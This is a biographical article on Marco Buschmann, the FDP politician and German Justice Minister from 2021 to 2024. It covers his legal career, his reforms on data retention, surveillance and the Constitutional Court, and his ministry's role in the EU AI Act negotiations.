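# Marco Buschmann: FDP politician and German Justice Minister, 2021–2024

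## How did Marco Buschmann become a leading FDP politician?

Marco Buschmann, born in Gelsenkirchen in 1977, is a lawyer and a politician in the Free Democratic Party (FDP), Germany's liberal party, which favours free markets and civil liberties. He was Federal Minister of Justice from December 2021 to November 2024, and sat in the Bundestag, the directly elected federal parliament, from 2009 to 2013 and again from 2017 to 2025. Before becoming minister, he ran the FDP's headquarters and then the daily business of its parliamentary group. After leaving the ministry, he was briefly the party's general secretary, and he returned to practising law in February 2026.

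### Training and first years as a lawyer

Buschmann joined the FDP and its youth wing in 1994, while still at school. According to the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Dr Marco Buschmann*, the official CV from his time as minister, he studied law at Bonn from 1998 to 2004 and passed the first state examination, which tests knowledge of the law, in 2004. He then trained at the regional court in Essen, as part of the roughly two years of practical training that German law graduates spend in courts, prosecutors' offices, public authorities and law firms. In 2007, in Hamm, he passed the second state examination, in which candidates draft judgments and pleadings from a case file. Only this examination qualifies graduates to work as attorneys or judges.

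That year he became an associate in the Düsseldorf office of the international law firm White & Case. The publication list in the firm's profile of him, *Dr. Marco Buschmann*, begins with articles on finance and company law. One from 2008, written with Alexander Reuter, deals with investors who buy up a troubled company's loans and then negotiate its restructuring. Others cover enforcement clauses in transferable loans and the treatment of shareholder loans.

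According to the ministry's CV, Buschmann worked at a law firm until 2013, throughout his first term in parliament. In some accounts, this work ended in 2009. The later date is possible because German members of parliament may keep outside work.

### List place 20

Germans have two votes in a federal election, one for a candidate in their constituency and one for a party. The second vote largely decides how many seats each party gets. In every state, party delegates draw up a ranked list of candidates before the election, and voters cannot change the order. If a party earns ten seats in a state and has won no constituency there, the first ten people on its list enter the Bundestag. But a party normally needs five percent of the second votes nationwide to get any list seats.

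The FDP hardly ever wins a constituency, so its politicians depend almost entirely on the party list to enter parliament. Buschmann stood in Gelsenkirchen in 2009 and won a seat from place 20 on the list for North Rhine-Westphalia. The FDP had just won 14.6 percent of the vote, the best result in its history, and 93 seats. North Rhine-Westphalia has a little over a fifth of Germany's voters, so its list was likely to get about twenty of those seats. Place 20 was therefore only just high enough, and in an ordinary year it would not have won him a seat.

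From 2009 to 2013 the FDP governed as junior partner to Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats. Buschmann sat on the legal affairs committee, chaired the FDP group's working group on legal policy, and became its spokesperson on the subject in 2013. His articles from these years mostly deal with company law, including at the European level. One covers the European Commission's ideas for corporate governance, and its title asks whether they are old wine in new bottles. Another discusses a common European contract law. In 2013 he wrote about executive pay with Stephan Harbarth, then a Christian Democrat member of parliament and later president of the Federal Constitutional Court. Their title called for more transparency and more responsibility for owners.

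In September 2013 the FDP won 4.8 percent of the vote and was left without seats in the Bundestag for the first time since 1949. Buschmann lost his seat regardless of his position on the party list.

### Party headquarters, 2014–2017

According to Christian Lindner (2025), he was elected party chair in December 2013, a few weeks after the FDP's Bundestag group had ceased to exist. The party's executive committee appointed Buschmann federal managing director, the head of the national headquarters, effective June 2014. This staff post does not require a seat in parliament.

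The party Buschmann now helped to run had no federal platform and much less money. In 2015 it began to campaign as the "Free Democrats", added magenta to its old blue and yellow, and cleared five percent in the state elections in Hamburg and Bremen. It is hard to establish how much Buschmann contributed to this recovery. The Creative Bureaucracy Festival's speaker profile, *Marco Buschmann* (2024), describes him as one of the architects of a successful realignment, but such profiles are meant to present speakers favourably. In *Die Mission der Freien Demokraten für unser Land*, an article for party members, Buschmann (2024) claimed only to have taken part in the party's reorganisation.

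His place on the party list is better evidence of his standing. In 2017 he was fourth on the North Rhine-Westphalia list, which Lindner headed. Even a party that barely cleared the threshold would get around thirty seats in a Bundestag of the standard size at the time, about six of them from that state. Fourth place was therefore safe as long as the FDP got back into the Bundestag, which it did with 10.7 percent of the vote.

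Lindner's trust clearly mattered too. When he picked Buschmann as general secretary in December 2024, the FDP quoted him as citing their close, trusting personal relationship and Buschmann's deep knowledge of the party headquarters. Such praise is expected when announcing an appointment, but Buschmann's earlier jobs also suggest that Lindner trusted him. Buschmann took over the headquarters six months after Lindner became chair, and when Lindner went on to lead the parliamentary group, Buschmann organised its work.

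### The doctorate and the right to property

While running the headquarters, Buschmann completed a doctorate in law, which the University of Cologne awarded in 2016. His thesis examines where the European Union's right to property comes from and what it protects. The early European treaties contained no list of fundamental rights, so judges had to develop the right.

Calliess (2022), in *Grundrechtsschutz durch den Gerichtshof der EU*, traces how the European Court of Justice developed fundamental rights protection. In 1964 the court established that European law takes precedence over national law. National courts could therefore not, in principle, test European measures against their own constitutions, and there was not yet a European standard to test them against. From 1969 the court began to fill this gap by treating fundamental rights as unwritten general principles of European law, which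 it said it drew from the constitutional traditions common to the member states. In 1974 it added human rights treaties as a guide.

The leading case on property is *Hauer* (1979), which concerned a European regulation restricting the planting of vines. The court first looked at the property clause in the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. The clause allows limits on the use of property in the general interest, but the court found it too imprecise to settle the case. So it compared the laws of the member states. All of them restricted how owners could use land, and all the wine-growing countries had binding rules on planting vines. None regarded such rules as incompatible in principle with the right to property. The European restriction was therefore of a kind that national legal systems already accepted.

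The court must decide what to do when those systems disagree. If it took the lowest common standard, Calliess explains, protection would be too weak, and national courts might stop accepting the precedence of European law. The highest standard would be hard to impose on states that understand the right differently. The court therefore makes an "evaluative" comparison, looking for the solution that best fits the aims and structure of European law. The judges have to start from the common traditions, but this method gives them a lot of discretion over the result.

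In his thesis, Buschmann tries to make that formula more definite. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, the book gives a comprehensive account of the property guarantee and is the first to develop a concept that clearly defines the "common constitutional traditions". Calliess cites the book repeatedly, for its overview of the national constitutions, for the comparative method and for *Hauer*.

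Calliess and Buschmann disagree about whether the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Solange I* ruling of 1974 prompted the European court to develop its fundamental rights. In that ruling, the German court reserved the right to test European law against German fundamental rights for as long as Europe lacked an adequate catalogue of its own. Calliess doubts the connection because the European court had started five years earlier, and he cites Buschmann for the opposite view. The dates support Calliess on how the case law began, but they don't settle whether pressure from Germany shaped later rulings, including *Hauer*.

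The right is now written into the Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to *Artikel 17*, a page by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), people may own, use, dispose of and bequeath possessions they have lawfully acquired. The state may take these away only in the public interest, under a law and for fair compensation paid in good time. Legislators may regulate how possessions are used as far as the general interest requires.

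The thesis appeared as a book in 2017. The CiNii library catalogue lists it as volume 14 of *Bibliothek des Eigentums*, a series commissioned by the German Property Foundation. Other volumes deal with expropriation, forest ownership and the state's access to its citizens' wealth. Buschmann soon took up the last of these subjects himself, in German constitutional law.

In April 2020 Saskia Esken, co-leader of the Social Democrats (SPD), called for a one-off wealth levy to help pay for the pandemic, as the Left Party had done a few days before. The FDP group responded with written questions to the government (FDP-Fraktion, *Corona-Vermögensabgabe zur Finanzierung der Krisenbewältigung*, 2020), and Buschmann was among the signatories. The same year he published an article on the constitutional limits of a wealth levy. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly lists one-off wealth levies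 among the sources of federal revenue, so opponents can hardly argue that it rules them out altogether and more naturally argue about their limits.

In "Liability Without Responsibility", a 2021 article in a volume honouring his old co-author Reuter, Buschmann set a bill on corporate sanctions against Article 14(1) of the Basic Law, which guarantees property. The bill would have given prosecutors and courts new ways to punish companies and created a register of the penalties, according to the questioners' summary in the Bundesregierung's *Folgen des Verbandssanktionengesetzes auf das Steuerrecht und Steuerstrafrecht*, the government's answer to another set of FDP questions. The business lobby had been making a similar case. The Stiftung Familienunternehmen, a foundation for family firms, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Integrität in der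 Wirtschaft* (2020) that a fine on such a firm comes out of its owners' property.

There are good arguments against using the property guarantee in this way. The Federal Constitutional Court has traditionally read Article 14 as protecting particular assets, not a person's wealth as a whole, so a duty to pay money does not automatically infringe it. Shareholders who profit when a company breaks the law also have less reason to complain when it is penalised. The Bundestag's research service notes that companies can invoke Article 14, but also that lawmakers must fairly balance the interests involved when they define the limits of property. A sanctions law could therefore be compatible with Article 14, depending on how heavy the penalties are and whom they affect. The bill quietly failed before the 2021 election, as the Augsburg criminal law scholar Kubiciel records, so nobody had to decide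 the point.

These writings show Buschmann's steady interest in company owners. In 2013 he wanted them to take more responsibility for what executives earn, and in 2021 he objected to their bearing the consequences of wrongs they had not committed.

### Running the parliamentary group, 2017–2021

Back in the Bundestag, Buschmann became first parliamentary manager of the FDP group (*Erster Parlamentarischer Geschäftsführer*; English sources often say "chief whip"). The group's chair sets the political line and gives the major speeches, while the manager runs the group's daily work, including who speaks in which debate and for how long, which motions the group tables, and whether its members turn up to vote. The manager also negotiates constantly with the managers of the other groups. In the Green group (Grüne Bundestagsfraktion), according to its brochure, the manager briefs members on the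 course of each sitting week. Buschmann also sat on the Council of Elders, where the groups settle the Bundestag's agenda and divide up the committee chairs.

Much of the FDP's opposition work took the form of minor interpellations, which are written questions from a parliamentary group to the government. The government has to answer in writing, normally within two weeks. The process involves no debate or vote, so even a small opposition group can send as many as its staff can write. In a 2023 interview with the news site *Legal Tribune Online*, which the FDP reprinted as *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, the interviewers credited Buschmann with more than 2,800 of them during the four opposition years, or over thirteen a week.

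The figure comes from the journalists, and Buschmann did not dispute it. It counts the questions submitted by a group he organised, and he certainly did not write them all himself. The wealth-levy questions list a handful of colleagues first, with Buschmann among the many names that follow in alphabetical order. The figure also does not show how many of the answers revealed anything new.

The pandemic dominated the second half of the term. The FDP accepted that the state had to act but thought some restrictions went too far. In April 2021 it voted against the "federal emergency brake", a law that imposed night curfews and limits on private contacts wherever infection rates passed a set level. Its members of parliament then challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld those measures that November. A month before the April vote, the FDP-Fraktion (2021) had published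 a review of its four years' work, with a foreword signed by Buschmann. The review emphasized instead that the crisis had made digital schooling, efficient administration and faster building necessary rather than optional.

In the 2023 interview, Buschmann granted that the pandemic had put lawmakers under time pressure. He said the health minister deserved respect for later admitting that the previous government had overreacted in its treatment of pupils and students, and he supported an inquiry by independent experts.

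### The coalition talks of 2021

The FDP won 11.5 percent in September 2021 and entered negotiations with the SPD and the Greens. Buschmann belonged to the FDP's small leadership group, together with Lindner, Volker Wissing and Bettina Stark-Watzinger. He later said he was present when the parties argued at length over the wording on data retention, a dispute that continued after he took office.

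The three parties formed a "traffic-light" coalition, named after their colours, with Olaf Scholz of the SPD as chancellor. The FDP's four leading negotiators took the party's four ministries. Lindner went to finance, Wissing to transport and Stark-Watzinger to education, and Buschmann became Minister of Justice on 8 December 2021.

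## What did he change, and fail to change, as Justice Minister?

The Federal Ministry of Justice drafts Germany's civil and criminal law and the rules of court procedure. It also checks other ministries' bills for compatibility with the constitution, which gives the minister some say over colleagues' plans. But a ministry's draft becomes government policy only once the cabinet adopts it, and in a coalition any partner can usually hold it up. Buschmann stopped several measures this way, and the SPD delayed some of his.

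### Reforms that became law

One of his first bills repealed section 219a of the Criminal Code, a 1933 provision against advertising abortions. Courts had applied it to doctors who merely described the service on their websites, including Kristina Hänel, whom a court in Giessen fined €6,000 in 2017. From 2019, practices could state that they performed abortions, but not which methods they used. Buschmann presented the repeal in January 2022, and the Bundestag passed it that June. The opposition Christian Democrats objected that the state must protect unborn life and that advertising would make abortion look like any other service. Buschmann replied that anyone could spread falsehoods about abortion online, while qualified doctors risked prosecution for giving the facts. The repeal left the law on abortion itself unchanged, including compulsory counselling.

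The Self-Determination Act replaced a 1980 law that required two expert opinions and a court decision before people could change their first name and registered gender. Since 1 November 2024, they have only had to give three months' notice and make a declaration at a registry office. Minors aged 14 or over need consent from their parents or a family court. Buschmann prepared the bill with the Green family minister, Lisa Paus, and the Bundestag passed it in April 2024. The best-known objection was that men could use a declaration to enter women's saunas and changing rooms. Buschmann answered that owners would keep their right to decide whom they admit, and the act includes a clause to that effect. Trans organisations complained that the clause invited exclusion, although it only restates existing law.

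The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, which the Bundestag passed in September 2024, fit the FDP's programme best. Companies now keep accounting vouchers for eight years instead of ten, employers can send most employment contracts by email, and hotels no longer need registration forms from German guests. The government estimated that the act would save businesses about €944 million a year. Business associations found this too little, and Buschmann pointed to a wider package, including other laws, worth more than €3 billion. Anne Brorhilker, a former prosecutor who had investigated tax fraud by banks, raised the more serious objection that banks could soon shred the evidence. The Bundestag responded only by delaying the change for banks and insurers by a year.

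Buschmann's smaller reforms drew less attention. German courts set fines in daily rates based on income, and people who did not pay used to serve one day in prison for each rate. Since February 2024 they have served one day for every two rates. Since May 2025 married couples have been able to share a double surname.

### Protecting the Constitutional Court

The reform likely to last longest passed six weeks after Buschmann left office. Until then, most rules on the structure of the Federal Constitutional Court stood in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority in the Bundestag can change. Buschmann (2024), in *Keynote speech by Dr Marco Buschmann, Federal Minister of Justice*, described how a government might exploit this. Its majority could add two senates (chambers) to the court's existing two and fill them with political allies. He said that something similar had happened in Hungary,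 and that Poland had lowered the retirement age for judges to replace unwanted ones with loyalists.

The plan moved existing rules from the statute into the constitution, where only two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, can change them. Under these rules, 16 justices sit in two senates, serve a single 12-year term and retire at 68, but stay on until parliament elects a successor. The rules also make the court's decisions binding and let it set its own rules of procedure.

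The coalition needed the Christian Democrats' votes, and the four parties introduced the bill together. The Bundestag adopted it on 19 December 2024 by 600 votes to 69, with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) against, and the Bundesrat approved it the next day.

The parties left out the rule that a justice needs a two-thirds majority to be elected. That rule is still only in the statute, so a simple majority could abolish it and then choose justices alone. Putting it in the constitution would have risked letting a third of the members block appointments permanently. The amendment instead allows a law under which the other chamber may fill a post if the first fails to do so in time.

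Germany's amendment makes it much harder to take over the Constitutional Court by legal means, but Poland's experience suggests that it can't do much about a government that ignores the constitution. Poland's constitution already fixed the number of judges on its Constitutional Tribunal and their terms of office. In 2015 the president refused to swear in judges whom the outgoing parliament had lawfully elected, and the new majority put its own in their place.

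### The case for liberty online

Buschmann explained the thinking behind much of his digital policy in *Law and Freedom in the Digital Age*, a speech he gave in Berlin on 14 September 2023. His premise was that democracy cannot exist without fundamental rights. He argued that without free speech, voters cannot have the open debate they need to form a democratic will, so elections become a formality. Protecting these rights, he said, requires independent courts.

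He then applied the German test of proportionality, under which any restriction of liberty must be suitable, necessary and appropriate for its purpose. He argued that the threshold for state intervention should be as high online as offline. He thought surveillance of everyone fails the test, partly because people who feel watched behave differently even if nobody looks at their data.

But Buschmann wanted police to patrol the internet and more people to be convicted for threats and aggressive insults. He argued that prosecuting these protects free speech, because they drive people out of public debate. He thought merely unpopular opinions deserve protection, relying on John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody has a standpoint from which to judge all other views definitively.

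In the speech, Buschmann treated the European Commission's 2022 plan to scan private messages as a clear case. The plan would have let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, which he compared to the state steaming open every private letter. The comparison is a little unfair, since a court or independent authority would have had to issue an order for a particular service, but it captures the effect, because an order could have covered all of that service's users, whether or not anyone suspected them. The German government as a whole opposed scanning encrypted messages, and in June 2024 the EU governments called off a vote for lack of a majority. Buschmann's SPD successor, Stefanie Hubig, later took largely the same position.

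### Quick freeze or data retention?

Telephone and internet traffic data shows who contacted whom, when, and from which mobile cell. Under data retention, providers must store this data on all customers in case the police need it. A 2015 German law required storage for up to ten weeks, but the regulator stopped enforcing it in 2017 after a court ruling. On 20 September 2022, the European Court of Justice ruled that the German rules broke EU law. Five weeks later, Buschmann's ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, had an alternative ready in a draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Sicherungsanordnung für Verkehrsdaten in der Strafprozessordnung* (2022).

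The ministry's *Infopapier Quick Freeze Verfahren* (2024) describes quick freeze as a two-stage process. Suppose the police find a murder victim but have no suspect. They can still ask a court to order providers to preserve relevant data, such as data about phones used near the scene. In urgent cases the prosecutor can give the order first, according to an FDP argument paper (2024). The provider then keeps data it would otherwise delete, but does not hand it over. If the investigation later points to someone, the police need a second court decision to see the data.

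The weakness is that a provider can only freeze data it still has. This matters most for IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Police often learn that someone has uploaded images of child abuse from a particular address. They then need the provider to tell them whose connection it was, but providers commonly delete that information within days.

Nancy Faeser, the SPD interior minister, therefore wanted to make storing IP addresses mandatory. She argued that they are often the only lead in such cases and that the European court had allowed for it. The detectives' association BDK (2025) later gave the same reason for supporting storage.

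Faeser had the better legal argument on this point. In his 2023 speech, Buschmann included IP addresses in the data retention he opposed and cited the European court in support. But since 2020 the court had applied looser rules to IP addresses than to other traffic data, allowing general storage to fight serious crime for no longer than strictly necessary. In April 2024 it relaxed the rules further, on the condition that providers keep the addresses strictly separate from other data.

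The evidence on effectiveness is more mixed. Buschmann said that data retention had had no measurable effect on solving crimes in Germany, where providers had applied it only from 2008 to 2010. Figures from the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which the Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) cites, suggest that storing IP addresses does help to identify users. The BKA examined about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. Investigators could have traced about 85% of them to a connection with 14 days of storage, and about 90% with 26 days. The party, which opposes any retention, acknowledges that the figures may not hold for other crimes. The figures support Faeser's basic claim, but also suggest that a few weeks of storage would bring most of the benefit.

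In April 2024 the coalition agreed on quick freeze, while the FDP accepted an extension of rent controls. Buschmann called the agreement "a good day for freedom and security" in the FDP's *Ein Meilenstein für die effektive Strafverfolgung* (2024). It fell short of the speech, in which he had said the coalition would remove data retention from German law. According to heise online's *Instead of data retention*, the old provisions were to stay on the books as "dead law" at the SPD's request, and Faeser kept pressing for IP storage. The Bundesministerium der Justiz published its second draft (2024), under the same title as the first, in October. The coalition collapsed within weeks, before the cabinet had adopted the draft.

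In December 2024 the FDP group introduced the plan for traffic data preservation orders as its own bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Sicherungsanordnung für Verkehrsdaten in der Strafprozessordnung* (Kuhle, Lieb et al., 2024). The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended.

### Secret searches and face matching

In August 2024 the press obtained a draft from Faeser's ministry that would have let BKA agents secretly enter and search homes when there were signs that someone was preparing a terrorist attack. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Minister of Justice Buschmann rejects Faeser's BKA plans*, Buschmann told the newspaper *Bild* that such searches would be "a complete taboo" and that the plan would pass neither the cabinet nor parliament.

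The same draft would have let the police match faces against images on the internet and use AI to analyse their data. Buschmann said he rejected "such ideas", which might have meant the whole draft, but the only power he named was the secret search of homes.

On 23 August a man stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen. Six days later Buschmann and Faeser presented a security package together. It left out secret searches, which Buschmann had clearly ruled out, but he accepted the inclusion of face matching, which affects far more people.

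In *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung*, the legal scholar Schindler (2024) examined the original bill for the Bundestag. It would have let the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators compare faces and voices with publicly accessible material online. Schindler granted that the police might need this power, since a journalist had used face recognition to find photographs of Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction terrorist group who had been in hiding for decades. He also didn't think it violated human dignity. But he warned that a search would cover, without their knowledge, many people who had done nothing to prompt it, including some who had never agreed to having their pictures online. Poor images would produce many false matches, perhaps more often for some ethnic groups. The bill also didn't define "biometric data" or make clear whether police could search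 with an artificially aged photograph or a computer-generated sketch. Schindler concluded that the provisions, as drafted, did not meet constitutional requirements.

These objections resemble Buschmann's own case against data retention, since both measures cover people who aren't suspected of anything. Unlike data retention, face matching uses material already online and starts from a particular investigation. The coalition tightened the conditions before the vote, including by requiring a court order. The Bundestag passed the package on 18 October 2024. That day the Bundesrat approved the part on asylum and weapons but rejected the bill containing the police powers, which states led by Christian Democrats thought too weak. Face matching therefore did not become law under Buschmann.

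Hubig took it up again in spring 2026 with a draft that required only a prosecutor's order, according to heise online's *Digital dragnet*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that searching the internet for a face requires first building a database of faces, and that the EU's AI Act forbids authorities to build one by indiscriminate collection. The ministry maintained that it would create no such database. By September 2026 the government had three bills on digital investigative powers before parliament, and expert opinion at a hearing ranged from support to complete rejection, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026).

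The taboo on secret entry was also broken, but for a different authority. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag voted by 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, for an intelligence reform (Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026)). The reform lets the domestic intelligence service secretly enter homes under certain conditions, for instance to copy data from a device or disable weapons. Agents always need prior approval, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026).

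### The release of Vadim Krasikov

In the summer of 2024 Buschmann had to decide whether to release Vadim Krasikov, whose return Russia demanded in exchange for prisoners it held. In August 2019 Krasikov, travelling as Vadim Sokolov, had shot Zelimkhan Khangoshvili dead in a Berlin park. Khangoshvili was a Georgian citizen who had fought against Russia in Chechnya. A Berlin court sentenced Krasikov to life in prison in December 2021 and found that Russian state agencies had ordered the murder.

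The Federal Prosecutor General, Jens Rommel, was responsible for carrying out Krasikov's sentence. The justice minister can give this office instructions, and in late July 2024, according to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Buschmann instructed Rommel to release Krasikov. The legal basis was section 456a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets the authorities stop enforcing a sentence when they deport or extradite the prisoner. Some accounts mistakenly cite section 459a, which concerns payment terms for fines. Krasikov was not pardoned; his conviction stands, and Germany can enforce the rest of his sentence if he returns.

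On 1 August Russia and Belarus freed 16 people, and ten people, including Krasikov, went to Russia. The whole government decided on the exchange and Chancellor Scholz took responsibility for it, while Buschmann gave the formal instruction. Buschmann called Krasikov's release a bitter concession. Critics feared that it would encourage Russia to take more hostages and reassure its agents that Moscow would get them home. Supporters pointed to the people freed in the exchange, including political prisoners who might have died in custody.

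### What became of the unfinished bills

After the 2025 election, the Christian Democrats and the SPD formed a government, and the FDP, which had opposed IP storage, was no longer in parliament. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) combines the two ideas Buschmann and Faeser had fought over. Internet providers would store every customer's IP address for three months, along with the port numbers needed to tell apart customers who share an address. They would not store which websites people visit, according to Brandenburg's justice ministry (MdJD Brandenburg, 2026). For other traffic data, the bill provides for a preservation order.

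The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) describes this order as a quick-freeze procedure. Teichmann (2026) calls it close to quick freeze but not a pure form, because investigators can secure data before they meet all the conditions for obtaining it. Buschmann's version also allowed that, so his idea has largely survived, but as a supplement to data retention instead of a replacement for it.

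According to the Piratenpartei, Niko Härting of the Bar Association said at a hearing on 7 October 2026 that the government had chosen the three months arbitrarily. Härting also objected that police could find out who was behind an address even in cases of insult. The bill requires an initial suspicion for this, but no court order. It was still before the Bundestag in mid-November.

Buschmann's planned law against digital violence followed the same logic as quick freeze. His ministry published an outline in April 2023. That September, Buschmann explained that someone attacked online by an anonymous user could ask a court for the user's identity. The court would order the platform to keep the data on that one post, and would release them only if it found the post unlawful. Critics noted that the outline covered far more than violence, including disputes over restaurant reviews. The cabinet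 never adopted a bill.

Hubig's version reached the cabinet in October 2026 (Bundesregierung, *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt*, 2026). It keeps a simpler way for victims to obtain information but relies much more on criminal law, with new offences for deepfakes and voyeurism (Schebitz, *Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt*, 2026). It would also criminalise fake accounts and accessing videos of rape, and create a right to have criminal content deleted (Köver, *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden*, 2026).

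Buschmann's family law plans fared worst. In January 2024 he proposed that when a woman married to another woman gives birth, her wife should automatically become the child's second legal parent, as a husband does. Under existing law the wife has to adopt the child. He also wanted to give parents more freedom to settle custody by agreement, and to split maintenance more evenly between separated parents who share care. After he left, the ministry published drafts, but only for discussion. In 2025, after the Constitutional Court had set parliament a deadline, Hubig put forward a much narrower bill on biological fathers who want to become legal fathers.

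## What part did he play in the rules on artificial intelligence?

Buschmann's ministry and Robert Habeck's economy ministry jointly led Germany's negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (BMWK, 2024). The pairing suited the law because the AI Act mostly treats AI systems as products, which are the economy ministry's field, but also protects fundamental rights and limits what police and courts may do.

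The two ministries represented Germany's position in Brussels but could not decide it alone. Germany can normally vote for an EU law only if its ministries agree, so Volker Wissing, the digital minister and Buschmann's FDP colleague, could hold up a vote in favour.

### Rules according to risk

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse for it. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must meet technical and organisational requirements, including managing risks, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. For low-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

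Rules like these depend on knowing what a system is for. That is difficult with a foundation model, a large AI model that can do many tasks, from writing poems to assessing loan applications. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the member states and the European Parliament each drafted some. Parliament wanted to place duties directly on the models' developers.

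### The non-paper on foundation models

The talks stalled on 10 November 2023 because Germany, France and Italy rejected stricter rules for the most powerful models, as Jascha Bareis recounts in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council, where the governments negotiate, wanted developers to test before release whether users could get around a model's safeguards, and outsiders to audit the model afterwards.

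On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper (an informal position paper). It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of statutory rules for foundation models (quoted in Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2023). Developers would publish a technical data sheet, or model card, for each model. The cards would contain information about the model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). A European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches of the code.

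The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. On this view, a hospital that uses a model for diagnosis creates a risk that the model's developer may not have foreseen, so the law should regulate the diagnostic system. They also warned against writing untested norms into law while the technology was changing quickly. France and Germany each had a young developer of such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Bareis thinks pressure from these companies explains the governments' position.

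The argument about uses is sound for many harms, but weak where the flaw is in the model. Bareis pointed out that security gaps and biases can spread from one model into every application built on it. Under the three governments' plan, thousands of smaller companies and public agencies would have had to deal with these problems instead of a few developers. These customers usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so they would have struggled to fix them.

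Bareis also said that the plan had no outside checks and no sanctions. The paper did allow for sanctions, but only after repeated breaches, so a developer could have broken the code at least once without penalty. In a letter of 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the act would be a "historic failure". Table.Media reported two days later that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation.

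No published account seems to link Buschmann personally to the non-paper, and Agence Europe's report names no minister. Wissing defended the German position in public, and according to Table.Media he wanted standards bodies to regulate AI models. As a lead ministry, the justice ministry presumably knew of the paper and accepted it, but that doesn't show whether Buschmann worked on it or what he thought of it.

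The negotiators reached a deal in early December. On 7 December, while the talks continued, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a briefing by the Science Media Center (2023) that the act looked in better shape than anyone had expected two days earlier, because the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models.

The final act requires all developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of especially powerful models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can impose fines.

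The three governments lost on their main point, but the final rules kept part of their idea. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and those who don't sign one must show it in another adequate way. Neither Parliament nor the member states had proposed such codes before the non-paper. The economy ministry also gave the German government some of the credit for keeping the duties limited and simple. The first code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late, after three public drafts.

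### How Germany came to vote yes

The deal still needed the member states' approval, and in January 2024 it was unclear whether Germany would give it. An EU law of this kind needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote, and Germany usually abstains when its coalition partners cannot agree. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 40 percent of the population, so they could have blocked the act with one other country.

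Wissing was holding out against the compromise, but not all of the AI industry wanted him to succeed. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, expressed surprise at the doubts over Germany's approval. It had its own criticisms of the act, especially of how it defines AI, but feared that its failure would do more damage, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months.

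Four days later Wissing, also an FDP minister, gave up his opposition to the compromise, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), and the justice and economy ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. It is not known whether Buschmann helped persuade Wissing. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the act unanimously.

### What Buschmann said about the act

In his clearest public statement on the AI Act, Buschmann called that day "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe". He said the act struck the right balance between innovation and protection from risks, and made Europe a pioneer because no comparable legal framework existed anywhere else. He added that this balance would last only if lawmakers monitored and evaluated how AI develops.

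The statement appeared in a government announcement, where ministers can be expected to praise the result. In the same announcement, Habeck also spoke of balancing potential and risk, but he put more weight on legal certainty and on sparing companies red tape. Buschmann's point about monitoring had a practical basis, since the negotiators had already had to rewrite the proposal once because of ChatGPT. He did not say which developments would call for stricter or looser rules.

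He also did not mention catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause harm on a vast scale. The announcement refers to "systemic risk" in the ministries' account of the act, but not in Buschmann's own words. His 2023 speech on freedom in the digital age, his main statement on the subject, did not deal with AI. None of this shows whether he takes catastrophic risk seriously. He seems to have made no prominent public remarks on AI since he left office.

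The act came into force in August 2024. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties would then start no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The EU amended the act in 2026.

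Germany's implementing law was also left to the next government. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, presented it to the Bundestag in March 2026. In his speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Wildberger (2026) described a founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the United States was quicker and simpler. The bill gives a central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy. Authorities that already supervise particular products keep their responsibilities, according to the Institut für Europäische Politik (2026), and a new independent chamber within the agency is to oversee sensitive systems, such as those for law enforcement and the courts. Euro Security's trade-press article *AI Regulation* says the Bundestag's decision created the institutional basis for this,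 but leaves open how well the arrangement will work.

### Facial recognition in public places

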